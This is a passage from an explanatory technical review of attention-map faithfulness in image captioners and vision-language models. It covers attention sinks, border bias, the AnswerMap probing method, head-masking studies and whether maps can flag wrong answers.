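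Alternative weights should also differ from the original weights by more than weights ordinarily differ between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight further models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights were surprisingly stable on single sentences from film reviews. They varied widely between runs on notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the alternatives Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

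Finally, they trained complete models to imitate the original's outputs with weights as different as possible. One imitator scored 0.905 on film reviews, against 0.902 for the original, although the distance between their weights was 0.615 out of a maximum of 0.69. So a consistent model can produce similar outputs with very different attention, although the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace's search found for equally similar outputs.

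Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The table shows the model's F1 score with each set.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Film sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
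| Imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, so they aren't arbitrary. The imitator's weights were mostly poor guides. The test shows that the original weights mark words that are informative for the task, but it doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Nor do accurate predictions guarantee an informative attention map. On both film datasets, the imitator predicted about as well as the original model, but its weights were worse guides than equal weights.

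Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply refutes the strongest conclusion in Jain and Wallace's paper, that alternative weights discredit the actual ones. It does not refute their finding that weights often agree poorly with other measures of importance, or Serrano and Smith's finding that weights rank the importance of vectors imperfectly. Wiegreffe and Pinter also wrote that models that imitate the original's predictions with different weights should give pause to anyone looking for one true, faithful interpretation. The best-supported cause of these problems is that encoders mix information between words before the attention layer, since both critical studies found much better results for encoders that keep words separate. Image encoders also mix information, and transformers mix it across the whole picture.

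Later work has narrowed the question without fully settling it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical paper, notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and it cites a later argument that the answer depends heavily on the task. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several fixes, including corrections for vector length and for the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. It also cites Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova, who asked in 2020 why researchers should worry about the faithfulness of attention when other saliency methods already exist.

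Serrano and Smith warned that their test may not carry over to models that choose among thousands of words, where almost any change can alter the decision. A captioner is such a model, and unlike these text classifiers, it also takes the words it has already written as input.

### The image or the earlier words?

Suppose a captioning model has generated "a dog next to a fire". In many training captions, "hydrant" follows "fire", so the previous word and the decoder's state may supply nearly all of the score for "hydrant". The attention map still has to highlight some part of the image. If the photograph contains a hydrant, the bright area may well lie on it and look like evidence that the model recognised the hydrant at this step. But the image may have mattered earlier, when the model generated "fire", or may have had very little influence.

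Sun and colleagues tried to separate the two influences with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides an output score backwards among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. They applied it to Lu and colleagues' adaptive attention model and to grid-TD, a variant with two recurrent layers. Both models add the attention summary to the decoder's state just before predicting a word, so LRP first divides the word's score between the summary and the state. It then divides the summary's share among the image cells and the sentinel. It traces the state's share back to that step's inputs (the previous word, an average of the whole image and the previous state) and repeats this for each earlier step, back to the start of the caption. In grid-TD, each step's attention summary also receives a share. Finally, LRP passes the shares that reach the image at all steps down through the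 encoder to the pixels.

For example, suppose "hydrant" has a score of 5, with 1 point from the current summary and 4 from the state. If 3 of the state's 4 points trace back to the word "fire" and 1 to the average of the whole image, then "fire" receives 3 points and the image receives 2 (ignoring the sentinel). The attention map for "hydrant" shows only how the model weighted the cells behind the 1 point from the current summary.

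This division doesn't explain why the model attended where it did, because LRP treats the attention weights as fixed numbers. If the word "fire" steered attention towards the hydrant, LRP doesn't count that influence towards the relevance of "fire".

### Removing regions and words

Sun and colleagues checked the pixel maps on a photograph that grid-TD captioned "A man in a suit is speaking into a microphone". For "suit", the maps from LRP and Guided Grad-CAM marked the shoulder, collar and tie knot, whereas attention spread over the sleeves and chest. Covering the upper part of the picture with white changed "suit" to "shirt" in the caption, but covering the lower part left "suit" in place. They describe this evidence as anecdotal, which is fair because it comes from one picture and has no random control.

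In their much larger test of earlier words, Sun and colleagues deleted the three with the highest LRP scores. With grid-TD, these deletions lowered the probability of 71 per cent of grammatical words and 55 per cent of object words, while random deletions did so for 17 and 12 per cent. This fits the idea that grammatical words depend more on the sentence and object words more on the image, though more than half of the object words also depended measurably on the sentence. Choosing which words to delete by their gradients worked about as well as using LRP. In the adaptive attention model, deleting the words that LRP ranked highest lowered the probability in more than 90 per cent of cases, but random deletions did so in roughly 80 per cent. That model seems to depend so heavily on an intact sentence that the test is weaker evidence about LRP.

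Deleting a relevant word can have a small effect. In a separate test on the word "is", deleting the most relevant earlier word lowered the probability of "is" by 0.01 on average, while deleting a random word raised it by 0.13. Part of any change may come from the broken sentence, since a caption with a missing word is an unnatural input, like a photograph with a grey patch.

### Location and hallucination

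The researchers also measured what share of each map's positive score fell inside the annotated box of the object the word named. LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM all did better than attention across more than 5,000 correctly named objects per captioner. Sharper detail explains some of the advantage of LRP and Guided Grad-CAM, but it can't explain Grad-CAM's, because Grad-CAM's maps are as coarse as attention maps.

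Guided Grad-CAM located objects best, although it fails the test of randomising the network's weights. The result is therefore better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness. The sign of the scores was more informative, since negative LRP scores lay mostly outside the boxes, as expected if they mark evidence against the word. Negative Guided Grad-CAM scores lay largely inside the boxes, so their sign seems to have no such meaning.

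Distinguishing the influence of the image from that of the text can help explain why a model hallucinated a word. In the Flickr30K dataset, the captions of 7,078 out of 29,000 training images mention a shirt. When the adaptive attention model trained on these captions wrote "shirt", it was wrong 65 per cent of the time. In one such case, LRP gave the image negative scores for "shirt" and some of the earlier words positive scores, which suggests that the word came from patterns learned from the training captions. In a different kind of error, grid-TD wrote "cellphone" for a picture of a person with a cup. The LRP map marked the edges of the cup and the hand, so the model had probably mistaken the cup for a phone. The attention maps did not distinguish the two errors.

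To test this more broadly, Sun and colleagues reduced each map to one number per word and measured how well that number separated words the image supports from hallucinated ones. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported word scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, so guessing gives 0.5. The study's first version, *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention*, and the later version, *Explain and Improve*, report results for different captioners and word lists.

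| Number used to judge the word | Grid-TD (first version) | Adaptive attention (later version) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.602 |
| 1 − β, the weight not on the sentinel | 0.54 | 0.6005 |
| Attention | 0.53 | 0.560 |

LRP did best in both versions, but in the later one its lead over 1 − β is far too small to be meaningful in a sample of about 1,700 words. The captioner computes β anyway, so that comparison gives little reason to run LRP just to flag doubtful words. An AUC of 0.60 is also weak, since it means the score would wrongly rank a randomly chosen pair of one supported and one hallucinated word 40 per cent of the time.

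Attention weights that add up to 1 over the image have the same average for every word, so they can't show when the image as a whole had little influence. LRP doesn't have this limit, but like any measure of the image's influence, it can't expose errors such as the one in the cup example, where the model had real visual evidence for "cellphone" but misread it.

Sun and colleagues then used LRP in training. They strengthened the features that supported a predicted word, weakened those that counted against it, and trained the captioner further on the adjusted predictions. On Flickr30K, the precision of frequent object words rose in all eight captioners tested, by 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points compared with ordinary further training. On the larger COCO dataset, it rose in five and fell slightly in three. General measures of caption quality barely improved and sometimes dropped. The gains suggest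 that the relevance scores carry usable information about hallucination, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from LRP itself because the study did not test random or attention-based adjustments for comparison.

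## Do attention maps of current vision-language models mark the evidence the model uses?

The captioners that Sun and colleagues tested are older and much simpler than current vision-language models. When researchers draw a current model's attention weights over a photograph, the brightest patches often lie on empty background or in a corner, far from anything the question mentions.

### Attention sinks

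Image transformers had this problem before vision-language models did. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Timothée Darcet and colleagues reported that a few patches have vectors far longer than the rest and attract a large share of the attention. As a remedy, they proposed adding spare positions, called registers, to the input, which can play this role in place of the patches.

In *See What You Are Told* (2025), Seil Kang and colleagues described a similar effect in vision-language models, where some image patches receive a lot of attention whatever the question. They called these patches visual attention sinks, identified them by extreme values in a few dimensions of their vectors, and proposed redistributing that attention over the rest of the image.

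Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, asked what turns a patch into a sink. They studied ten models on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large photographs, with a box marking each object. They counted a patch as a sink if it lay outside the box and received at least 100 times the average attention for an image patch. In seven of the ten models, sinks received between a quarter and four fifths of all attention on the image in the layer where they were strongest. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, had about four sinks per image, which together received 66 per cent of the attention on the image.

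Language models have sinks of their own. One position in the text draws attention regardless of its content, because its key vector scores highly with almost any query. Zhang and colleagues found that visual sinks are patches whose keys point in nearly the same direction as the key of this text sink. They measured the alignment with a cosine, after subtracting the average image key $\bar{k}$ from both the patch's key $k_j$ and the text sink's key $k_t$:

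$$c_j = \frac{\langle k_j - \bar{k},\; k_t - \bar{k}\rangle}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_t - \bar{k}\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the same direction. In the models whose layers all attend to the whole prompt, the median for sinks was between 0.95 and 1.00, while other patches stayed near 0. The alignment also causes the attention. When Zhang and colleagues removed the shared direction from the sinks' keys, the sinks' share of the image attention fell to zero, whereas removing a random direction changed nothing. When they gave eight random patches the text sink's key, those patches drew 91 to 97 per cent of the image attention.

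For example, suppose a head gives the text sink a score of 4, a visual sink in the sky 3, the frisbee 1 and the grass 0. The table shows the weights and the resulting map before and after lowering the visual sink's score to 0. The map is made by keeping only the image weights and rescaling them.

| | Weight before | Share of the map before | Weight after | Share of the map after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
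| Text sink | 0.70 | not shown | 0.92 | not shown |
| Visual sink | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Frisbee | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.21 |

Nearly all the attention that the visual sink loses goes to the text sink. The attention on the frisbee hardly changes, but the frisbee becomes the brightest region in the map.

The real models behaved similarly. In the four models that have sinks and attend to the whole prompt in every layer, Zhang and colleagues moved the sinks' keys back to the middle of the range for image keys. The text sink's share of the question's attention rose by 10 to 21 percentage points, and attention on the object did not change. The most attended patch was never inside the box before the edit, but afterwards it was inside for 16 to 72 per cent of images, depending on the model. Accuracy changed by at most three points.

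The answers barely changed because sinks contribute little to the attention output. They received 29 to 77 per cent of the image attention in the layer studied, but their value vectors are short, so they supplied only 3 to 16 per cent of the output's length. Kobayashi and colleagues had found the same pattern for the separator token in BERT.

A raw map from one of these models is therefore brightest where the model gets almost no information, which can mislead a program that uses the map to choose a region. When Qwen3-VL-8B became uncertain, Zhang and colleagues let it zoom in on the most attended window of the image. That window missed the object 78 per cent of the time with the raw map and 10 per cent of the time with the cleaned one.

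Cleaning removes a known error, but the remaining bright patches may still not mark evidence the model uses. Zhang and colleagues tested forcing the freed attention onto the image instead of letting it return to the text. Attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times, but accuracy did not improve.

Some models' maps can't be cleaned this way. Most layers of Gemma-4, a family of models from Google, attend only to a limited stretch of the preceding text and image, so the question's tokens often can't attend to the text sink. A few image patches serve as sinks instead. Their value vectors have ordinary length, and removing their alignment changed the model's output without clearing the map. A bright patch in Gemma-4's map may therefore influence the answer even if it contains nothing relevant.

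The share of image attention that goes to sinks seems to depend more on the language model than on the image encoder. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same encoder but different language models, and the share was 2 per cent in one and 24 per cent in the other. Two models could therefore produce very different maps of the same photograph for reasons unrelated to its content.

### Borders and corners

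Raw attention also favours the edges of the picture. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) recorded the attention of four models on 1,800 pairs of images and questions, averaged over every layer and head. The researchers divided the share of attention that a group of patches received by the share of the image it covered, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. For comparison, they did the same with boxes that people had drawn around the regions needed to answer the questions.

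| | Outermost patches | All other patches | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64 (top left) |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29 (bottom left) |
| GLM-4.1V | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79 (top right) |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86 (top right) |
| Boxes drawn by people | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87 (not on the border) |

If the outermost patches cover 30 per cent of the image, a ratio of 1.20 means that they receive 36 per cent of the attention. That is slightly more than their share of the area, but the corners are much brighter. Each model has its own corner that is bright across many photographs, so a bright corner in one map is weak evidence about that photograph. A viewer would need to know whether the corner is brighter than usual for that model.

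### AnswerMap

Instead of correcting attention maps, one can ignore the weights and question the model about parts of the image. *AnswerMap*, a paper of September 2026 from KAUST in Saudi Arabia and Edge Hill University in England, does this with few questions. A program cuts the image into $K$ horizontal strips and $K$ vertical strips. It shows each strip to the model on its own and asks whether the thing in the query is present, with "yes" and "no" as the only permitted answers. It doesn't wait for the written answer but takes the scores $z$ that the model gives to the two words:

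$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}, \qquad M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}}\, p_j^{\text{column}}$$

The value of each cell in the map is the probability for its row times the probability for its column, so the map is the outer product of the two sets of probabilities. With eight strips each way, 16 runs of the model give a map of 64 cells. Occlusion on the same grid needs 65 runs, one with each cell covered and one with the whole image visible.

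Suppose a frisbee is in the left cell of the middle row of a 3 by 3 grid. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the strips that contain the frisbee and 0.1 for the others, the frisbee's cell gets 0.81, the other cells in its row or column get 0.09, and the rest get 0.01. With one frisbee at the top left and another at the bottom right, two rows and two columns get 0.9, so all four corners of the map get 0.81, although two of them are empty. The paper acknowledges this flaw.

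Narrower strips don't necessarily give a better map, because the model must still recognise the object in a strip. In a trial on 296 images, the map matched the model's pointing best with six strips in each direction and hardly at all with 40. A more robust variant makes one map with three strips in each direction and another with five, then multiplies them. The strips' edges fall in different places, so the product is finer than either map.

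AnswerMap's developers proposed two tests that need no human annotation. In the agreement test, they ask the model to point at a described object, then check whether the map is high at that point. The score is an AUC, the probability that the cell with the point ranks above a random cell. In the deletion test, they take questions the model answered correctly, grey out the image at the map's eight highest cells, ask again and count how often the answer changes. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The agreement test used 800 descriptions of objects. The deletion test used 400 questions from TextVQA, about writing in photographs, and 800 from GQA, about objects and their relations.

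| Map | Agreement (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap, 8 by 8 | 0.82 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 33.2 | 8.8 |
| Attention, "best" layer | 0.38 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.46 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 0.49 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

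The variant with three and five strips raised the agreement to 0.85. Two controls tested whether the location comes from the image. The AUC was exactly 0.5 with a blank image and 0.475 with strips from a different photograph. Filling the deleted cells with a blur instead of grey made almost no difference on TextVQA.

These are good results, but AnswerMap's developers were testing their own method, and the agreement test favours it. "Is it in this strip?" and "where is it?" are nearly the same question, so a consistent model will give matching answers, an advantage that attention maps don't have. The deletion test is fairer, and on that test the gap between AnswerMap and plain occlusion is small. On three other models, including one with 30 billion parameters, the two methods were less than one percentage point apart. AnswerMap's clearest advantage over occlusion is that it needs a quarter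 as many runs.

The paper's conclusion that attention fails both tests is also somewhat too strong. On TextVQA, deleting the region with the most attention changed more than twice as many answers as deleting a random region, although on GQA it changed slightly fewer. The agreement score was not low for every model, since attention scored 0.63 on Qwen3-VL-8B, well above chance.

Even for the smaller model, another layer might have had a higher AUC than 0.38. The developers chose the "best" layer by comparing all 36 with the model's pointing, yet the last layer has a higher AUC on all three datasets in the paper. The chosen layer does better on another measure, the correlation between the map's average position and the point (0.22 against −0.04).

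Sinks can hardly be the only cause of the below-chance score, although the paper attributes it to them. If four sinks outrank the right patch in an image with 200 patches, the AUC falls by only 0.02. A score of 0.38 means the right patch typically ranks below more than half of the image. A bias toward the border, which covers many patches, is a more likely contributor.

AnswerMap shows where the model recognises something relevant to the question. The paper argues that this guarantees reliance on the image "by construction", since strips differ only in their content. The bright spot in the map does depend on the image, but the answer to the original question may not. A model that answers "green" to "what colour is the grass?" from habit could still find the grass in the strips. The map's highest value didn't predict whether the model had needed the image to answer (AUC 0.49).

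A related weakness of the deletion test is that a changed answer does not always mean the model lost evidence it needed. For some TextVQA questions, the model gave the same correct answer with or without the image. Deleting AnswerMap's region still changed 22 per cent of these answers, compared with 2.4 per cent for a random region. The model hadn't needed the region, so the rest of the picture must have misled it. Only about one in nine questions were of this kind, too few to account for the main result.

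### Replacing the weights with noise

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, tested whether the learned attention weights matter. In a chosen range of layers, they replaced part of the attention scores with preset ones, which came from the image encoder, from how much colour and detail each patch contains, or from random noise.

Accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose slightly. With noise in layers 1 to 27 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it rose from 86.5 to 87.5 per cent on POPE, a test of whether a model can tell if a named object is in the picture, and fell from 63.3 to 62.9 per cent on MathVista, a test of mathematics with diagrams. With noise in layers 18 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on POPE rose from 74.4 to 75.0 per cent.

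If noise can replace a set of weights without harming the model's performance, a map of those weights can't show what that performance depended on. The map may accurately record how the model averaged the patches, but the averaging made little difference. This is a stronger challenge than Jain and Wallace's alternative weights, because Xi and colleagues used much cruder replacements in complete, working models, while Jain and Wallace needed a separate computer search for each text.

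Equal accuracy doesn't show that attention to the image is irrelevant. A model can lose some correct answers and gain others, and the benchmarks may require little information from the image. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) found that removing a substantial share of the image positions lowered scores on a widely used hallucination benchmark only very slightly. A test that barely depends on the image can't show whether the model attends to the right part of it.

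A head whose attention weights are replaced with noise still passes on a blend of many image patches, which may be enough to tell that a photograph contains a dog, but not where the dog is.

Xi and colleagues also compared the vectors before and after each step in 15 models. They found that attention mostly rearranged information among positions, while the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, added new directions to the vectors. If this is right, even a perfect attention map shows only where information moved from and omits much of the processing that turns it into an answer.

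### A few heads do most of the locating

The best evidence for attention maps comes from individual heads. In a second 2025 paper, *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs a Few Attention Heads for Visual Grounding*, Kang and colleagues looked for heads whose attention is concentrated in one place, and kept those that their procedure selected most often across many examples. The maps of these localisation heads matched the objects described in the text. But Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model needs these heads.

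Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, added that test in August 2026. They gave models a description such as "the man on the left" and asked for a box around the object. For every head, they added up the attention that the words of the answer paid to patches inside the correct box:

$$\Theta_h = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \frac{1}{|Q_s|} \sum_{t \in Q_s} \sum_{j \in B_s} \alpha_h(t, j)$$

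Here $S$ is the set of examples, $Q_s$ the positions of the answer in example $s$, $B_s$ the patches inside the box, and $\alpha_h(t,j)$ the weight that head $h$ puts on patch $j$ when the model produces the answer at position $t$. A head that puts an average of 60% of its weight inside the box scores 0.6.

They then masked the 20 heads with the highest scores, about 2 per cent of the total, and asked again. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of correct boxes fell to about 7 per cent, while masking 20 random heads left it at 86 per cent. The drop was large in all eleven models they tested. The models still wrote valid coordinates, but for the wrong place, so the masking specifically damaged their ability to locate things.

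The same heads mattered for other tasks. In Qwen3-VL-8B, masking them lowered accuracy from 78 to 37 per cent on a spatial reasoning test and from 88 to 75 per cent on a counting test. Five to ten annotated examples were enough to identify nearly the same heads as 200 examples did.

It is unclear how this fits with Xi and colleagues' experiment, which also used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and MathVista. Masking 20 heads lowered the MathVista score by about 10 points, whereas adding noise in 27 layers lowered it by less than half a point. The noise may have left the important heads partly intact, or a blurred view of the image may do less harm than no view at all. Adding noise to only those 20 heads would help show which explanation is right.

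*Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on where heads attend. The study examined answers about direction, such as whether one object is to the left of another. It ranked heads by activation patching, which copies a head's output from one run of the model into another and measures the effect on the answer. Disabling 0.4 to 1.0 per cent of the heads, depending on the model, removed at least 90 per cent of the score difference between the right answer and the wrong one.

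If so few heads locate the object, averaging over all heads will hide their signal. Suppose 20 heads out of 1,000 each put 0.5 of their attention weight on the frisbee, while the other 980 each put 0.2 on a sink and 0.01 on the frisbee. The average is about 0.02 for the frisbee and 0.196 for the sink, so the sink looks about ten times brighter on the map. This may explain why averaged maps can look useless even when the model has located the object.

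(An average needn't always fail. Hutchinson and colleagues, who average over all heads and layers, report that a deletion test supports their maps of charts and other data graphics. *AnswerMap* tested single layers and rollout, so its results don't contradict theirs.)

A map from selected heads is thus a better candidate than an average, but Park and colleagues' result doesn't show that such a map is faithful. They chose heads whose attention fell inside the correct boxes, so maps from these heads naturally look right on similar tasks. They also switched off heads rather than regions of the image, which proves that the model needs the heads, but not that it needs the patches those heads highlight in any one photograph.

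The method of choosing heads matters too. Masking Kang and colleagues' localisation heads harmed performance less than masking the heads chosen by Park and colleagues, so a head can attend to the right object without being among those that most affect the model's performance. Choosing heads also requires annotated examples. When AnswerMap's developers tried to pick localisation heads from each image alone, the maps did no better than chance. They did not test the published version, which would have been a stronger baseline than a single layer.

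### Removing what the model attends to

*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use the image patches they attend to by masking the 30 per cent with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 percentage points across three families of models, even though the sharpness of an attention map barely predicted whether the answer was right. Some of that fall may simply come from losing nearly a third of the image.

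The largest effect comes from a model built to retrieve information from the image. Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026), in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*, added a separate module to Qwen3-VL-8B. The model generates text describing what to check, the module uses that text to guide its attention to the image, and the result is fed back into the model before it continues. Training rewarded the module when the answer was right and the module's attention resembled that of another vision model.

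On V*, masking the regions that the module attended to most lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, from 83.8 to 36.5 per cent. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points. This is strong evidence that the highlighted regions contained something necessary. However, the test is easy to pass on V* because each question depends on one or two small objects. Masking the regions highlighted by any map that found those objects would lower accuracy by a similar amount, even if a different program had made the map. And since the map comes from an added module, the result doesn't transfer to the attention weights of ordinary models.

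Training for better maps can also change what a model writes. Berger and colleagues rewarded a model when its attention in two chosen heads matched the objects mentioned in its written reasoning. The reward could rise because attention shifted towards those objects or because the text changed to fit the existing attention. To find out which had happened, they gave the model identical texts before and after training. Attention to the mentioned regions did not increase in the two heads, though it rose slightly across the layer as a whole. The maps matched the text better mainly because the model now wrote shorter reasoning steps that referred to larger regions.

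*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) found that a model's deep layers often focus on the relevant evidence even when the model answers wrongly. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) audited heatmaps for chest X-rays and found that every vision-language model it examined failed at least one of three tests of location and causal importance.

These mixed results may partly reflect differences between images. Xurui Song and colleagues argue in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026) that faithfulness varies from input to input. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their work, often no single attended region is necessary. The model may not use the regions it attends to, or several of them may contain the same evidence, as with the two dogs in the park. Hiding all the attended regions together, and comparing the effect with that of hiding random regions, could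 distinguish these two explanations.

### Models that outsiders can't open

Every experiment on heads, keys or weights requires access to the model's internals. Users of closed models such as GPT-6 don't have that access, so they can't draw attention maps, remove sinks or mask heads. Results from open models with a few billion parameters may or may not apply to the systems that many people use.

Outsiders can still change a model's input and observe its output. AnswerMap needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and its developers ran it on GPT-6-sol through OpenAI's API. For the query "a truck number 14 on a snow bank", an 8-by-8 grid took 16 calls and highlighted two trucks in the same rows. Combining several grids took 58 calls and narrowed the map to the truck with the right number. These are single examples, and the paper reports no deletion test on GPT-6-sol.

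If an interface returns only text, a user can cover the relevant part of the image and repeat the question several times, then do the same with an equal-sized region elsewhere for comparison. This takes more effort than looking at a heatmap, but it tests the model that gave the answer.

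## Can a map reveal that a caption or answer is wrong?

People who see a heatmap next to a caption usually want to know whether to believe the caption. A common rule of thumb is to trust the output if the map is sharp and lies on the right object, and to doubt it if the map is scattered or lies elsewhere. This rule could work even if the maps aren't faithful, as long as they look different when the model is wrong. Researchers can test this by comparing maps for right and wrong answers.

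### Sharp maps and right answers

Mann and colleagues ran this test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the attention on every image patch over all heads and all words of the answer, then rescaled the result to add up to 1. They summarised the shape of the map in two numbers. One is its entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i m_i \log m_i$$

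Here $m_i$ is patch $i$'s share of the attention. Entropy is low when a few patches hold most of the attention. With four patches, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while equal shares give 1.39. The other number measures how many separate bright areas the map has. Mann and colleagues kept only the patches with the top 30 per cent of the attention, counted the connected pieces and subtracted one, so a single compact spot scores 0.

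If sharp maps tended to accompany correct answers, the number of areas and the entropy would both correlate negatively with correctness. Over 3,090 questions, the correlations were 0.001 and −0.012 respectively. The 95 per cent confidence intervals exclude negative correlations stronger than about −0.05.

A single compact spot may be the wrong ideal for the 2,000 questions about counting or spatial relations. In a picture of three baseball players, for example, LLaVA's attention correctly formed three separate areas, but the model still answered "four" with a probability of 0.92. However, the result was the same for the 1,000 questions from POPE, which only ask whether an object is present. The table gives the AUC of several signals for separating right answers from wrong ones on the POPE questions.

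| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| The model's probability for its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the hidden state of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

Mann and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input, to predict whether LLaVA's answers were right. Using the attention maps from all 32 layers, the probe reached an AUC of 0.725. The maps therefore contain some information about correctness, but in combinations of layers that nobody could judge by eye.

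The hidden-state probe did much better, at 0.956, but a simple linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored only 0.620. Across four benchmarks and three models, the best-layer probes beat the model's own probability in only 7 of 12 comparisons. Probes also need answers already marked right or wrong. Sampling ten answers and checking whether they agree takes ten times the computation, but it works for closed models because it needs no access to the model's internals.

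Individual answers help explain the zero correlation. Mann and colleagues examined 100 of LLaVA's errors and found that in about 15 per cent the attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. For example, the model sometimes attended only to the chair but answered "no" to "Is there a chair?". About 22 per cent of right answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day. Someone who followed the rule of thumb would trust those wrong answers and doubt those right ones.

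The near-zero correlation is compatible with the fall in accuracy that Mann and colleagues found when they masked the most attended patches, because a model can depend on the information in those patches and still produce a wrong answer.

The study has an important limit, however. It measured how sharp the maps were but not whether they lay on the right object, and averages over all heads can look sharp merely because of an attention sink. It refutes the first half of the rule of thumb more firmly than the second. (Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, report the same correlations from the same 3,090 questions, so the two papers provide one result, not two.)

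### The right region and the wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Zhining Liu and colleagues tested whether the location of attention differs between right and wrong answers. They used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence, many of them about text in documents, receipts and photographs. For each layer, they compared the attention per patch inside and outside the box. In the deeper layers, patches inside the box received much more attention than those outside, both when the answer was right and when it was wrong. They call the wrong answers with this pattern "seeing but not believing".

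To get one map per question, Liu and colleagues selected the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the evidence boxes on a small set of examples. They also smoothed away any patch more than ten times as bright as each of its neighbours, which probably removed some attention sinks. In the Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 models, these maps ranked evidence patches above other patches with an AUC of 0.79 to 0.85. Averaging over all layers gave only 0.57 to 0.69. A map can therefore locate evidence well and still be a poor warning of errors, because it may look right even when the answer is wrong.

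Liu and colleagues then used the maps to highlight the evidence. They multiplied the brightness of each patch's pixels by $0.5 + 0.5e$, where $e$ is the patch's score between 0 and 1. This leaves the top-scoring areas unchanged and darkens the rest by up to half. When they asked eight models the same questions about the highlighted images, the share of exactly correct answers rose by an average of 5.67 percentage points.

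Four of the eight models behind that average, including the one with the largest gain (11.1 points), were given highlighting based on Qwen2.5-VL's attention. Their gains show that a hint from another model helps, but not that they had located the evidence themselves. The four models that used their own attention gained 4.6 to 6.5 points. Simply telling the models to attend to the visual evidence changed their scores by less than one point. A rival method based on last-layer attention, which located the evidence less well, also gained less on each of the four. This suggests that the location of the highlighting matters and that darkening part of the picture isn't enough.

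Most errors remained, though, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's improvement from 73.4 to 78.4 per cent removed only about a fifth of its wrong answers. Attending to the evidence may also not amount to "seeing" it. A model that attends to the right line of a receipt may still misread a digit, and attention weights can't show whether it misread the line or read it correctly and then ignored it. *SPD-Faith Bench* gives similar examples from pairs of pictures that differ in small details, where a model attended to the changed region but described the wrong attribute.

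### Evidence the model encodes but does not use

If a model calls a red traffic light green, the vectors at the light's patches might lack the information that it is red, or they might contain it and the model failed to use it. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, October 2026) estimated how often each happens in LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using questions about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs.

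Their test for encoded evidence extends the first step of TAM to the whole vocabulary and ranks the words by how well they fit each image position. Within the object's box, the researchers measured the share of competing words that ranked below the right one. If "red" ranks above six of seven other colours, its score is 0.86. A small classifier combined the scores from all layers to predict whether the model had encoded the attribute. A second classifier used attention to predict whether the model had located the object. Together they had an AUC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen against human annotations.

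The test found both kinds of evidence in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's. Some of these detections may be false, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let $q$ be the share of errors in which the test finds no evidence, and $q_{\text{noise}}$ the same share after they add noise to the object. The true share $\mu$ of errors with encoded evidence then satisfies

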